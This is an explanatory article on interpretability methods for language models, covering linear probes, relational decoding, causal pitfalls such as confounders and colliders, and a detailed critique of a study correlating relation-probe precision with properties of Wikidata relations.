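# Inferring mechanisms from correlations in interpretability studies: confounds, rival explanations and controlled interventions

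## What a probe measures and what a correlation with its accuracy means

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, often use probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that they train to predict a label from a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. Probes work better on some kinds of data than on others. For example, a probe may recognise sentences that place a star in a constellation almost without error but do badly on sentences in which one thing is part of another. These differences often correlate with a measurable property of the data, and researchers want to know whether the property explains them. To judge that, they need to know what a probe's score measures and what a correlation with it can establish.

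### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the text in a stack of layers. At every token and every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. These change with each input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

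The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum, leaving out some rescaling:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. A head computes how much weight the current token should give to each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the residual stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each token's activations separately with a nonlinear function, and researchers have linked MLP layers to the retrieval of stored facts. Because all these outputs are added together, a researcher can probe the whole stream or isolate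 a single head's contribution.

Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in a model's activation space. Researchers call these directions features. In superposition, a model stores more features than the space has dimensions, using directions that overlap. Barez and colleagues consider superposition a hypothesis about large language models, supported by evidence but not proven.

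### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations reveal which relation a sentence expresses. The researcher labels some sentences by relation, runs them through the model and stores the activations from one place in it. For each possible label, a linear probe has a constant and one weight per activation. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products and the constant, and picks the label with the highest total. Training adjusts the probe's weights until it makes few errors on the labelled sentences, and the researcher then scores it on sentences not used in training.

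Here is an invented result for thirty test sentences, ten for each of three relations:

| True relation | Probe chose "mother" | Probe chose "spouse" | Probe chose "constellation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| spouse | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| constellation | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all sentences that the probe labeled correctly, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Precision and recall describe one relation at a time. The probe labeled twelve sentences "mother" and was right about eight, so its precision for "mother" is 67%. Ten sentences were about mothers and the probe labeled eight of them correctly, so its recall is 80%. A probe that labeled every sentence "mother" would have 100% recall for that relation but only 33% precision.

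Precision for one relation also depends on which other relations are in the test set. Removing the ten "spouse" sentences raises precision for "mother" from 67% to 100%, although the activations for the "mother" sentences and the probe's weights stay the same. Low precision for a relation can therefore be due as much to a similar relation in the test set as to the relation itself.

A score also needs a point of comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a result of 87.8 is high or low. Answering that requires knowing what a trivial method would achieve. Guessing gets 33% with three equally common labels and about 6% with sixteen. Probes trained on a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing, often do much better than guessing. A probe's score depends on its design and training data, as well as on the model and the model's training data. Even with the same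 model and probe design, scores may differ between relations because of the sentences, the activations, or how well a linear classifier fits those activations.

### Classifying a relation and decoding an object

Much factual knowledge can be expressed as a subject, a relation and an object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is "plays the instrument" and the object is the trumpet. Relation classification means identifying the relation between two entities linked in a text, usually from a short list. Object decoding means predicting the object from the subject and a given relation, and the answer may be any token in the model's vocabulary. One task can be harder than the other, even for the same relation. For example, a sentence may make it obvious that one woman is another's mother, but the mother's name can't be inferred from the daughter's name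 alone.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied object decoding with a linear relational embedding (LRE), a linear map plus a constant that approximates how a model gets from a subject's representation to the object:

object state ≈ βW × subject state + constant

The subject state is the list of activations at the subject's last token in a middle layer. The object state is the final-layer list from which the model predicts its next token. W is a table of slopes that record how much each number in the object state changes when each number in the subject state changes slightly. The constant supplies the part of the object state that does not vary with the subject. Hernandez and colleagues computed the slopes from the model at eight example facts and averaged them, so an LRE, unlike a probe, involves no separate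 training on labels.

The factor β corrects for averaged slopes that were too shallow. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the formula so that the map starts from the average object state of some reference subjects and adds β times an estimate of how the new subject differs from them. Without β, the shared starting point dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

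Faithfulness is the share of cases in which an LRE gives the same top answer as the model, so an LRE that reproduces the model's mistake counts as a success. It varies widely between relations. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers. Hernandez and colleagues found that no linear method they tried passed 6% on the chief executives of companies. Their model, GPT-J, named 69 of those executives correctly, so it retrieved the information in a way that a linear map could not reproduce.

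High faithfulness can also be misleading. If a model gives one answer to nearly every subject, a map that ignores the subject will agree with it nearly every time. In experiments by Rohweder and colleagues, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they studied, and the standard scoring checks only the first token. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) therefore compares faithfulness with the score from always giving the most common answer, and its linear maps beat that baseline by 0.33 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Papers also define faithfulness differently. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for accuracy against the correct object rather than agreement with the model's answer. The two definitions are equivalent only on facts that the model gets right.

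### Readable, used, and made readable

A successful probe shows that a piece of information is readable from the model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, since activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. It also doesn't show why the information is readable. The reason could be the training data, the wording of the test sentences or the way the model arranges its features.

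A probe's low accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy. The information may be absent, it may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot decode, or the probe may have had too few examples to learn from.

A probe can read a property accurately whether the model uses that property heavily or hardly at all, so researchers have to change the activations and watch the output to find out about use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, after which the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues instead removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations, and found that removing a property that a probe read easily did not necessarily do much damage to the model's predictions.

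In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations appeared together in the training text of three models. They compared these counts with the quality of each relation's LRE, measured by how often an edit based on the LRE switched the model's answer to a chosen alternative. They preferred this measure to faithfulness because a model that repeats one token can inflate faithfulness. LRE quality had a correlation of 0.82 with joint appearances, 0.66 with the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 with the object's. Training frequency is therefore a serious candidate for what produces a linear representation, but the study doesn't establish that it does, because Merullo and colleagues observed the frequencies and did not set them.

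A correlation between probe accuracy and a property of the data bears on this same question of origin. However strong it is, it gives no information about whether the model uses what the probe decodes. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) found that probe precision across sixteen relations correlated with three properties of those relations. This finding helps show where probes succeed but doesn't explain why.

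### One relation, one data point

The unit of analysis is what counts as one observation. For the accuracy of a single probe, the unit is the sentence, and more sentences make the estimate more reliable. For a correlation between accuracy and some property of relations, the unit is the relation. Popovič and Färber used 700 sentences for each of 16 relations, 11,200 in all, but a graph of precision against such a property has only 16 points. More sentences per relation would make each point more reliable but would not increase the number of points.

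With sixteen independent points, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.84, by the standard approximation. Mistaking the 11,200 sentences for independent observations would give an interval of 0.59 to 0.61, making the estimate seem much more precise than it is.

A correlation across relations also need not hold within them. Rohweder and colleagues devised a score for how prominently a subject's activations already point to the model's answer before any relation is named. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between this score and faithfulness was 0.74. When they compared individual facts within each relation, the median correlation fell to 0.235, and for the universities people attended it was −0.40. They attribute much of the drop to faults in the dataset, such as surnames that lead the model to a different, better-known entity. Until better data exist,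 the finding applies to whole relations and predicts little about whether a linear map will work for a given person or city.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about models' internals. An association is a pattern in data that the researcher only observes. Their example is a probe that predicts with 92% accuracy, from layer-12 activations, whether a text's tone is positive or negative. In an intervention, the researcher sets one variable, lets the rest of the computation run normally, and observes what changes. Here the researcher would overwrite the part of the layer-12 activations that carries tone and see whether the model's output shifts.

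A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. For example, if a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a counterfactual question is what it would have produced on that run if its layer-5 activations had been those for the Colosseum. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactuals remain distinct from interventions even though a researcher can rerun a network on the same input, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. In their view, a rerun answers the counterfactual question only together with an explicit account of what else stays fixed, and most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

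An intervention tests the effects only of the variable the experimenter set. Overwriting activations tests whether the model uses them, but not whether having many possible objects makes a relation harder to classify, because the experiment never varied the number of objects.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so makes them correlate. Suppose a probe predicts from one layer whether a model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations at the probed layer and the refusal. Confounding can also occur in comparisons between relations. The relation "part of" is vague, so it has many objects in a knowledge base (a database of facts in subject-relation-object form). Its vagueness may also lead writers to express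 it in so many ways that the probe's precision falls. The number of objects and the probe's precision would then correlate without either affecting the other.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. For example, a sentence's wording can influence a probe's choice only through the model's activations, because the probe receives no other input. Similarly, suppose that frequent mention of a fact in the training text leads a model to store it in linear form, and that the linear form is what lets a probe succeed. The linear form is then the mediator, and comparing only facts stored equally linearly would hide the real effect of frequency. Holding a variable constant removes a misleading part of a correlation if the variable is a confounder but a genuine part if it is a mediator, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which it is.

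A collider is a variable influenced by two others, and selecting on it can make those two correlate. Suppose that, of 100 facts, half appear often in the training text and half belong to relations with few possible answers. The two properties are independent, so each of the four combinations has 25 facts. If the model answers correctly whenever a fact has at least one of these advantages, and only then, it gets 75 right. Among those 75, all the facts with many possible answers are frequent, but only half of those with few possible answers are. A researcher who kept only the correct answers would therefore find a correlation between frequency and the number of possible answers, created entirely by the selection.

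Selection of this kind is routine in work on LREs. Hernandez and colleagues scored only the facts that a model answered correctly, which for GPT-J meant 4,652 of 9,696. This was reasonable because they wanted to approximate how a model retrieves facts, and so needed cases in which it does. But a correlation computed on that 48% describes only facts that GPT-J gets right, and may be different or absent among facts in general.

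## A worked case: three properties that predict probe precision

Popovič and Färber studied where in a language model a linear probe can best identify the relation between two entities, and why it identifies some relations much better than others. Their study came out in April 2026 and appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July. They tested four models trained to follow instructions: LLaMA models from Meta with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model from Alibaba with 4 billion.

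### The sentences and the prompt

The sentences came from *FewRel* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), a public dataset of Wikipedia sentences that mention two entities linked by a relation in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. A sentence can mention a mother and her son without stating that she is his mother, so annotators checked whether a reader could infer the relation from the sentence alone. At least two annotators judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. Han and colleagues kept only one sentence per pair of entities within a relation, because a classifier might otherwise memorise the pairs. The dataset has 100 relations with 700 sentences each. Popovič and Färber used the 16 relations in its validation set.

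A language model processes text from left to right, so when it is about to produce an object it has no access to the words that follow, which sometimes reveal the relation. Popovič and Färber solved this with a fill-in-the-blanks prompt. They gave the model the whole sentence with the subject and object blanked out, asked for the completed text, and took activations from that text at the last token before the object. At that point the model has processed everything in the sentence except the object. Earlier research had also found that attention heads bring information about the relation to this position.

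One of their example sentences describes a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff. The subject is Jackie, the object is Tiger and the correct label is "child". The sentence never uses the word "child", but it does contain "wife" and "mother", which suggest two other relations among the sixteen.

Some sentences mention the object before the subject. If both names were blanked out, the second blank would be the subject, and the model would be recalling the relation in reverse, for instance a parent instead of a child. Popovič and Färber therefore blanked out only the object in these sentences.

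### From attention heads to a probe

The probe's input is the contribution of each attention head to the residual stream at the probed token. Popovič and Färber compute it as

contribution of a head = output matrix × sum over tokens (attention weight × value)

Here the value is the list of numbers that the head extracts from a token. The output matrix converts the weighted total into the format of the residual stream. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head contributes a list of 4,096 numbers, so one sentence yields about 4.2 million features.

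To reduce that number, Popovič and Färber used a ranking method from *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The method sorts the training sentences by one feature's value and measures how close to the top the sentences expressing a given relation rank. Suppose that two of ten sentences express the relation and a feature ranks them first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first of them and 2/3 at the second, so the feature's average precision is 0.83. A feature that ranks them first and second scores 1. Popovič and Färber kept the 3,000 highest-scoring features for each relation.

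Liu and colleagues had used the same cut-off of 3,000 for neurons in the MLP layers of Llama-2, as a compromise between covering the relevant neurons and keeping the set small. Their lists for similar relations overlapped heavily, with "mother" and "father" sharing 2,053 neurons. They thought this might be because the two relations had many subjects in common, but *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* attributes overlap between relations to the model's structure instead. It also reports that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, so a fixed 3,000 may suit some relations better than others. Popovič and Färber tried other cut-offs in an easier task and found that the average score hardly changed above 1,000. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy was 84.0% with 200 features per relation, 89.7% with 1,000, 91.1% with 3,000 and 91.3% with 5,000.

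### Five relations at a time

In that easier 5-way, 5-shot task, the probe chooses among five relations after training on five sentences for each. Popovič and Färber drew five relations at random, selected features and trained a new probe on the 25 sentences, then scored it on other sentences. They repeated this 500 times for each of five random seeds. At this stage they used only sentences in which the subject comes first.

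Probes on the attention heads' separate contributions were right 89.7% to 91.1% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing. Probes on the full attention state, which does not separate the heads' contributions, were right 75.1% to 86.8% of the time. Accuracy was about the same, 88.4% to 90.9%, when each head's contribution was first passed through the MLP layer. It fell to about 65% when the probe received only each head's contribution from the last token of the subject. Popovič and Färber suspect that this is partly because the annotated subject is not always the one the model attends to. In one sentence, the annotated subject was "World Serpent", but the signal came from "Jörmungandr", another name for the same Norse sea serpent.

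These scores show that the features are good enough to classify relations, but Popovič and Färber note that specialised methods exceed 97% on a harder version of the task.

Accuracy depends heavily on the number of training sentences. With one sentence per relation, accuracy for LLaMA-3.1-8B dropped from 91.1% to 42.8%, below the 58.9% for a probe on the full attention state. A likely reason is that the selection step picked features that scored well by chance. If there is one training sentence for each of five relations, a feature unrelated to any of them has a one in five chance of being highest on the right sentence. About 840,000 of the 4.2 million features would then score perfectly by chance, far more than the 3,000 selected. With five sentences per relation, an unrelated feature would have to be higher on five particular sentences than on the other twenty. The chance of that is about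 one in 53,000, so only about 80 features would score perfectly by chance.

### All sixteen relations

Popovič and Färber then made the task harder. The probe had to choose among all sixteen relations, still after five training sentences for each, and the test now included sentences in which the object comes first. They scored each relation by precision, recall and F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

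F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Its macro average, which gives every relation equal weight, ranged from 66.8% for Qwen3 to 72.1% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Part of the drop from 91% comes from the longer list of options. Accuracy for LLaMA-3.1-8B was 84.7% with ten relations and only sentences in which the subject comes first.

The average hides large differences between relations. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, in order of precision, with the three properties that Popovič and Färber compared with it:

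| Relation | Answer-set size | Entity connectedness | Lexical similarity | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constellation | 88 | 1.000 | 0.0318 | 98.8 |
| competition class | 1,298 | 1.005 | 0.0246 | 97.8 |
| voice type | 96 | 1.007 | 0.0283 | 94.2 |
| original language of film or TV show | 783 | 1.001 | 0.0498 | 90.0 |
| crosses | 15,572 | 1.085 | 0.0484 | 87.9 |
| position played on team | 408 | 1.005 | 0.0300 | 85.6 |
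| military, police or special rank | 1,908 | 1.001 | 0.0287 | 77.2 |
| sport | 2,170 | 1.001 | 0.0069 | 76.2 |
| located in or next to body of water | 23,979 | 1.096 | 0.0000 | 75.5 |
| main subject | 524,961 | 1.991 | 0.0000 | 69.6 |
| member of | 79,764 | 1.097 | 0.0000 | 68.8 |
| follows | 1,706,612 | 1.935 | 0.0000 | 65.9 |
| child | 1,216,423 | 1.998 | 0.0000 | 47.3 |
| mother | 371,609 | 2.000 | 0.0000 | 43.9 |
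| part of | 576,931 | 1.660 | 0.0000 | 40.5 |
| spouse | 826,642 | 2.030 | 0.0000 | 40.1 |

When the probe chose "constellation" it was almost always right, but when it chose "spouse" it was wrong six times in ten. In this model and the other three, "constellation" had the highest precision, and "child", "mother", "part of" and "spouse" had the four lowest. This agreement makes it unlikely that the ranking is specific to one model, though it adds no data points to the correlations.

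### The three properties

Answer-set size, which Popovič and Färber call output range, is the number of distinct objects that a relation has anywhere in Wikidata, regardless of which ones occur in the 700 test sentences. For constellations, the number in the table is 88 because astronomers divide the sky into 88 of them. Popovič and Färber use answer-set size as a rough measure of how specific a relation is, assuming that a relation with few possible objects has a narrower meaning.

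For entity connectedness, they sampled 1,000 subject-object pairs for each relation and counted how many Wikidata properties directly link the two entities. The average is 1 if the relation itself is the only link and 2 if there is typically one more. They counted only "truthy" statements. Wikidata's editors can rank competing statements about the same property, and Wikimedia defines the truthy ones as those with the best non-deprecated rank.

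Lexical similarity measures how much the sentences for one relation share distinctive words. Popovič and Färber represented each sentence by its TF-IDF weights, which are high for words that are frequent in that sentence but rare in the whole collection. They compared every pair of sentences for a relation by cosine similarity, which is 0 for two sentences with no weighted words in common and 1 for two with the same words in the same proportions. The figure in the table is the median over all pairs. They included this property as a check, because a probe might recognise recurring words instead of the relation. This concern is relevant to the dataset because Han and colleagues considered the variety of ways to express a relation its greatest difficulty.

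Precision falls as answer-set size and connectedness rise, and it rises with lexical similarity. The rank correlations with precision, calculated from the table, are −0.89 for answer-set size, −0.84 for connectedness and 0.84 for lexical similarity. A rank correlation compares how two measures order the relations, and it runs from −1 to 1. With only sixteen relations, such small differences in the strength of the correlations give no reason to prefer one property over the others.

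None of the three properties ranks the relations perfectly by precision. "Follows", the relation between an item in a series and the one before it, has the largest answer set, yet its precision is 22 points higher than that of "mother", whose answer set is less than a quarter as large. "Part of" has lower connectedness than "follows" and much lower precision. Lexical similarity is zero to four decimal places for half of the relations, so it cannot explain why precision within that half ranges from 40% to 76%.

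### How many heads the probe relies on

Popovič and Färber found a fourth correlation, with a quantity derived from the trained probes. They compute it from their HeadScore, which measures how much each attention head contributed to the probe's choice on a given sentence. To score a head, they take the probe's weights for the chosen relation and subtract an average of its weights for the other fifteen, in which the closest competitors count most. They then multiply each difference by the value of the corresponding feature and add up the products for all of that head's features. The score is positive if the head's contribution favoured the chosen relation and negative if it counted against it.

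They then ignored the signs, ranked the heads by the size of their scores, and counted how many were needed to reach 95% of the total. Suppose four heads have scores of 6, −3, 0.7 and 0.3. The sizes add up to 10. The two largest make 9, or 90%, and the third brings the total to 97%, so three heads are needed. Across the sixteen relations, precision was higher where fewer heads were needed to reach 95%.

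Answer-set size, connectedness and lexical similarity are fixed before anyone trains a probe. The number of heads depends on the weights the probe learned, so a different training method could change it even with the same model and sentences. The number of heads is therefore a poor candidate for a cause of low precision. If the activations contain no clear signal for a relation, a probe may well both spread its weights over many heads and make many errors. The unclear signal would then be a confounder.

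Popovič and Färber therefore describe it as a property of the probe. Because calculating it requires no correct labels, they suggest that a researcher with few labelled test sentences could use it as a warning that a probe is unreliable for some relation. They also point out that HeadScores explain the probe's decisions, not how the model computes its answer.

### The explanations that Popovič and Färber offer

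They suggest a possible mechanism for each of the three properties. A relation with a large answer set may be more generic, and therefore harder for the model to identify in a sentence. "Part of", for example, can link a chapter to a book or a province to a country. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* found no strong set of neurons specific to the relation between products and companies, but disabling the neurons for a narrower relation, between cars and their makers, had a much clearer effect. This supports the idea that broad relations are harder to locate inside a model, although the experiment did not measure probe precision or vary answer-set size on its own.

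High connectedness may mean that the model represents several relations between the same two entities at once. If it stores them in overlapping directions, as in superposition, a linear probe will have trouble telling them apart. The model could still produce the right object, so the difficulty would come from the probe and not, as in the explanation from generic relations, from the model.

The correlation with lexical similarity may mean that the probe, the model or both rely on recurring words. Popovič and Färber tested this by comparing the words that drove the probe's decisions with the words typical of each relation, and they concluded that such cues may contribute but are not the main influence. They write that their analysis "cannot disentangle" the remaining explanations and that doing so will require controlled interventions.

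Popovič and Färber's study gives readers more to evaluate than most correlational studies do. They named several mechanisms that could explain one pattern, tested the one that would have most damaged their interpretation, and published every relation's scores for all four models, so anyone can recompute the correlations. Their claim that the properties could help predict how well a probe will do on new relations needs more support, because their experiments cover only the sixteen relations in which they found the pattern. They could have tested it on the 64 additional relations in FewRel's training set, which have 700 sentences each.

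They also describe the study's limits. It covers English sentences and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Every test sentence expresses one of the sixteen relations, so the probe never has to recognise that none applies. A linear probe may also miss information the model stores non-linearly. They call answer-set size a coarse stand-in for how specific a relation is.

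## Check what each variable measures

A correlation between two measurements can come from the way researchers took them, even if the things they wanted to measure are unrelated. It is therefore worth checking whether each number reflects the property it is named after before looking for a mechanism behind Popovič and Färber's correlations. Social scientists call this construct validity. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from privacy research. To study how much private text a model leaks, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on that text several times. In ordinary pretraining, the model sees a text only once and usually forgets texts it saw early on. The fine-tuning experiments therefore overestimate leakage, and repeating them would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

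### Connectedness and the way Wikidata stores facts

The sixteen relations form two clusters by entity connectedness, although the measure can take any value from 1 upwards. Ten lie between 1.000 and 1.097, and six between 1.660 and 2.030. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, average precision is 85% in the low cluster and 51% in the high one. Replacing the sixteen values with "low" and "high" only changes the rank correlation with precision from −0.84 to −0.81, so nearly all of the correlation comes from the difference between the two clusters.

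For five of the six relations in the high cluster, Wikidata can store the same fact twice, once under each entity.

| Relation | Matching reverse statement | Connectedness |
|---|---|---|
| spouse | spouse | 2.030 |
| mother | child | 2.000 |
| child | mother or father | 1.998 |
| main subject | none found | 1.991 |
| follows | followed by | 1.935 |
| part of | has part(s) | 1.660 |

If Ben's entry names Anna as his mother, Anna's entry should name Ben as her child. WikiDP's *inverse constraint*, an entry drawn from Wikidata, uses this pair to illustrate the rule that the second entry must refer back to the first. "Spouse" is its own inverse. Martin and Patel-Schneider (2020), in *Wikidata Constraints on MARS*, report that in June 2020 a checking tool found just over 3,800 spouse statements without a counterpart, a small number for a relation that now has more than 800,000 distinct objects.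 Wikidata's *part of (P361)* names "has part" as the inverse property. CityGraph's copies of *follows (P155)* and *followed by (P156)* also have mirrored definitions, one for the item immediately before in a series and the other for the item immediately after. The title of one task on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track work on Wikidata, describes inverse statements as duplicating data.

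If the count covers both directions, a mother and son score 2 because Wikidata records one fact twice, even if nothing else links them. Popovič and Färber do not state which directions they counted, but their results suggest both. If they had counted only statements from child to mother, an average of 2.000 would require a typical person's entry to link to the mother through a second property. The value for "spouse" also suggests that they counted statements rather than distinct properties, because both directions use the same property. Recounting only the statements from subject to object would test whether the original count covered both directions. If it did, the values for "mother", "child", "spouse" and "follows" should drop to about 1.

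The relation "main subject", which links a work to its topic, doesn't fit the pattern. Wikidata lists no inverse for *main subject (P921)*, yet the relation's connectedness is 1.991. The 1,000 sampled pairs may have been unusual, or some other property may link works to their topics. Checking the list of sampled pairs would show which explanation is right.

If Wikidata stores one relationship twice, as "mother" and "child", the superposition explanation could still be right, because a model might also represent the two as separate facts that interfere with each other. But the measure would mainly show whether a relation has a reverse form in Wikidata. It would be weak evidence about how many different relationships two entities have, which the explanation depends on.

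### Lexical similarity at its floor

A measure has a floor effect when many different cases all get its lowest value. Lexical similarity has a severe one, since eight of the sixteen relations score zero. This happens because each relation's score is the median over all pairs of its 700 sentences (244,650 pairs), which is zero whenever more than half of the pairs have no weighted words in common. A relation in which 45% of pairs share a weighted word therefore gets the same score as one in which none do.

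A relation can therefore have lexical cues even when the median is zero. Suppose that every sentence about a marriage contains exactly one of the words "wife", "husband" and "married", each equally often, and that the sentences share no other distinctive words. Two random sentences would then share a cue only a third of the time, so the median would be zero. A probe could still recognise the relation from those three words.

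For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the eight relations that score zero for lexical similarity are also the eight with the lowest precision. Recording only whether the score is zero gives a rank correlation of 0.87 with precision, slightly higher than the 0.84 for the full score. Among the eight relations that score above zero, the correlation is only 0.24. The data therefore support a difference in precision between the two groups, but give little evidence that precision rises steadily with lexical similarity. Using the average similarity, or the share of pairs with any overlap, would distinguish among the relations that now all score zero.

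### What answer-set size counts

Answer-set size depends on how much Wikidata's editors have recorded, as well as on how specific a relation is. The number of mothers grows as editors add people, even though the meaning of "mother" stays the same, while the number of constellations will stay at 88 however many stars they add. Editors also leave some entries incomplete. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), a test of factual knowledge in language models, excludes relations with many such entries. One example is the materials an object is made from, for which Wikidata often lists only a few main components.

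The count also depends on the direction in which a fact is stored. "Child" and "mother" both link parents and children, but "child" has more than three times as many distinct objects. This is because several children can have the same mother, and "child" also covers fathers. It would be odd to conclude from these counts that "mother" is three times as specific. If a relation is specific when its questions have few answers, "mother" is among the most specific of the sixteen relations, because a person normally has one mother.

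A relation can also be broad in meaning but have few possible objects. Wiland and colleagues rejected the relation "country" as too broad because it links events, ships, roles, websites and other things to countries. Yet it would look fairly specific by answer-set size, since there are not many countries. A simple count also doesn't reflect how often each answer occurs. In an older dataset they examined, Antarctica was the answer for 72% of the places in the "continent" relation, because random sampling from Wikidata had picked up many small Antarctic islands. If the other 28% were spread evenly over six continents, the effective number of answers, calculated from the entropy of the distribution, would be about three instead of seven.

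Answer-set size is also closely related to the type of object. The seven relations with the smallest sets, from 88 to 2,170 objects, have objects from more or less fixed lists, such as voice types, sports and military ranks. The six with the largest sets, each above 370,000, have people, works or almost anything else as objects. The correlation between set size and precision might therefore reflect a difference between categories and named individuals.

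The correlations within each group are mixed. Among the seven relations with fixed lists, the rank correlation between answer-set size and precision is −0.75 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and between −0.64 and −0.71 for the other three models. Object type cannot easily explain this, though seven relations are very few. Among the six relations with the largest answer sets, the correlation for LLaMA-3.1-8B is only 0.09. Answer-set size is therefore more plausible as a graded predictor than connectedness or lexical similarity, but only for small answer sets.

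### Precision and the competing labels

Precision for a relation depends on the other labels a probe can choose, as the invented example with "mother" and "spouse" showed. Three of the sixteen relations in the real study concern close family. A probe that recognised a family relation every time but then chose at random among "mother", "child" and "spouse" would have a precision of 33% for each. The values for LLaMA-3.1-8B are 44%, 47% and 40%, and all twelve values across the four models lie between 37% and 48%. The probes may therefore be very good at recognising family relations but only a little better than chance at telling them apart.

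The labels make this distinction hard. CityGraph's definition of *child (P40)*, also copied from Wikidata, lists "mother of" and "father of" as alternative names for "child". A sentence about a woman and her son is therefore labelled "child" if the woman is annotated as the subject, and "mother" if the son is. To predict the label correctly, a probe has to identify which person is the subject as well as how the two are related.

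A confusion matrix, which shows how often the probe assigned each label to each true relation, would show how many errors confuse one family relation with another. Popovič and Färber published precision, recall and F1 for every relation, but no confusion matrix. Their scores still give a range. Every relation had the same number of test sentences, so suppose each had 100. The probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B would then have assigned a family label 317 times, 139 of them correctly, and mislabeled the other 161 family sentences. If all 161 received the wrong family label, 300 of the 317 family labels (95%) would have gone to family sentences. If none did, only 139 (44%) would have. A merged "family" relation could thus have one of the highest precisions in the study or one of the lowest.

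The same problem can affect other relations. In one of Popovič and Färber's examples, a sentence mentions that the ice hockey player Bob Bourne won the Stanley Cup "as a centre". The correct label is "position played on team", but the probe predicted "sport". This error lowers precision for "sport", even though the sentence is about a sport. Testing whether similar labels cause the low scores would require an experiment that changes the list of labels.

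Precision also depends on how often a probe predicts a label. For the original language of a film or TV show, the probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B had a precision of 90% and a recall of 91%. On Qwen3, recall was higher, at 94%, but precision was only 74%, because the probe predicted the label 27% more often than it occurred. A good check is to repeat the correlations with recall in place of precision. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, they become −0.82 for answer-set size, −0.81 for connectedness and 0.88 for lexical similarity. The overall pattern therefore doesn't depend on using precision, but the ranking of the three properties does, since lexical similarity has the strongest correlation with recall.

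### Weak first tokens and mistaken identities

Research on object decoding also has measurement problems, which matter for testing the same explanations with LREs. Rohweder and colleagues call a first token semantically weak if it reveals little about the full answer, as with the model's frequent answer "University". A map that always produced that token would agree with the model 59% of the time, which is also the faithfulness they measured for the relation between people and their universities. The score is therefore no evidence that the LRE can tell one university from another.

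They also calculated the share of each relation's distinct objects that have the same first token as another object. The share exceeds 25% for 6 of the 47 relations in the dataset and is highest for people's mothers, at 61%, and fathers, at 58%. For those two relations, the test is often closer to predicting a first name than identifying a person. Because both have hundreds of possible answers, this problem could distort a correlation between faithfulness and answer-set size.

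In a more extreme case, the relations linking US presidents to their birth years and election years both had a faithfulness of 1.000 at first. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had separated the space before each year from the digits, so faithfulness measured only whether the LRE and the model both predicted a space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. With the faulty values for these two of the 28 relations, the correlation between their score for a subject's activations and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

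Scoring complete answers is one way to avoid weak first tokens. Wiland and colleagues insert each candidate answer into a sentence, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and check whether the model gives the correct sentence the highest probability. This works for answers of any length, but the result depends on which wrong answers are included.

The other fault, reference competition, occurs when a model associates a subject's name with a different person or thing. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token that Rohweder and colleagues read from his activations was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word. They attribute this to a law firm called Thommessen, known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the activations pointed to machining and manufacturing, because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. An error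 on such a subject may not be evidence of how the model represents the relation. Different models may also interpret the same name differently, so cleaning the dataset once is not enough. Rohweder and colleagues recommend checking which entity each model associates with a name.

Popovič and Färber's probes predict relations instead of objects, so weak first tokens do not affect their scores. Mistaken identities are also less likely, because each name appears in a full sentence.

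### A checklist for measurements

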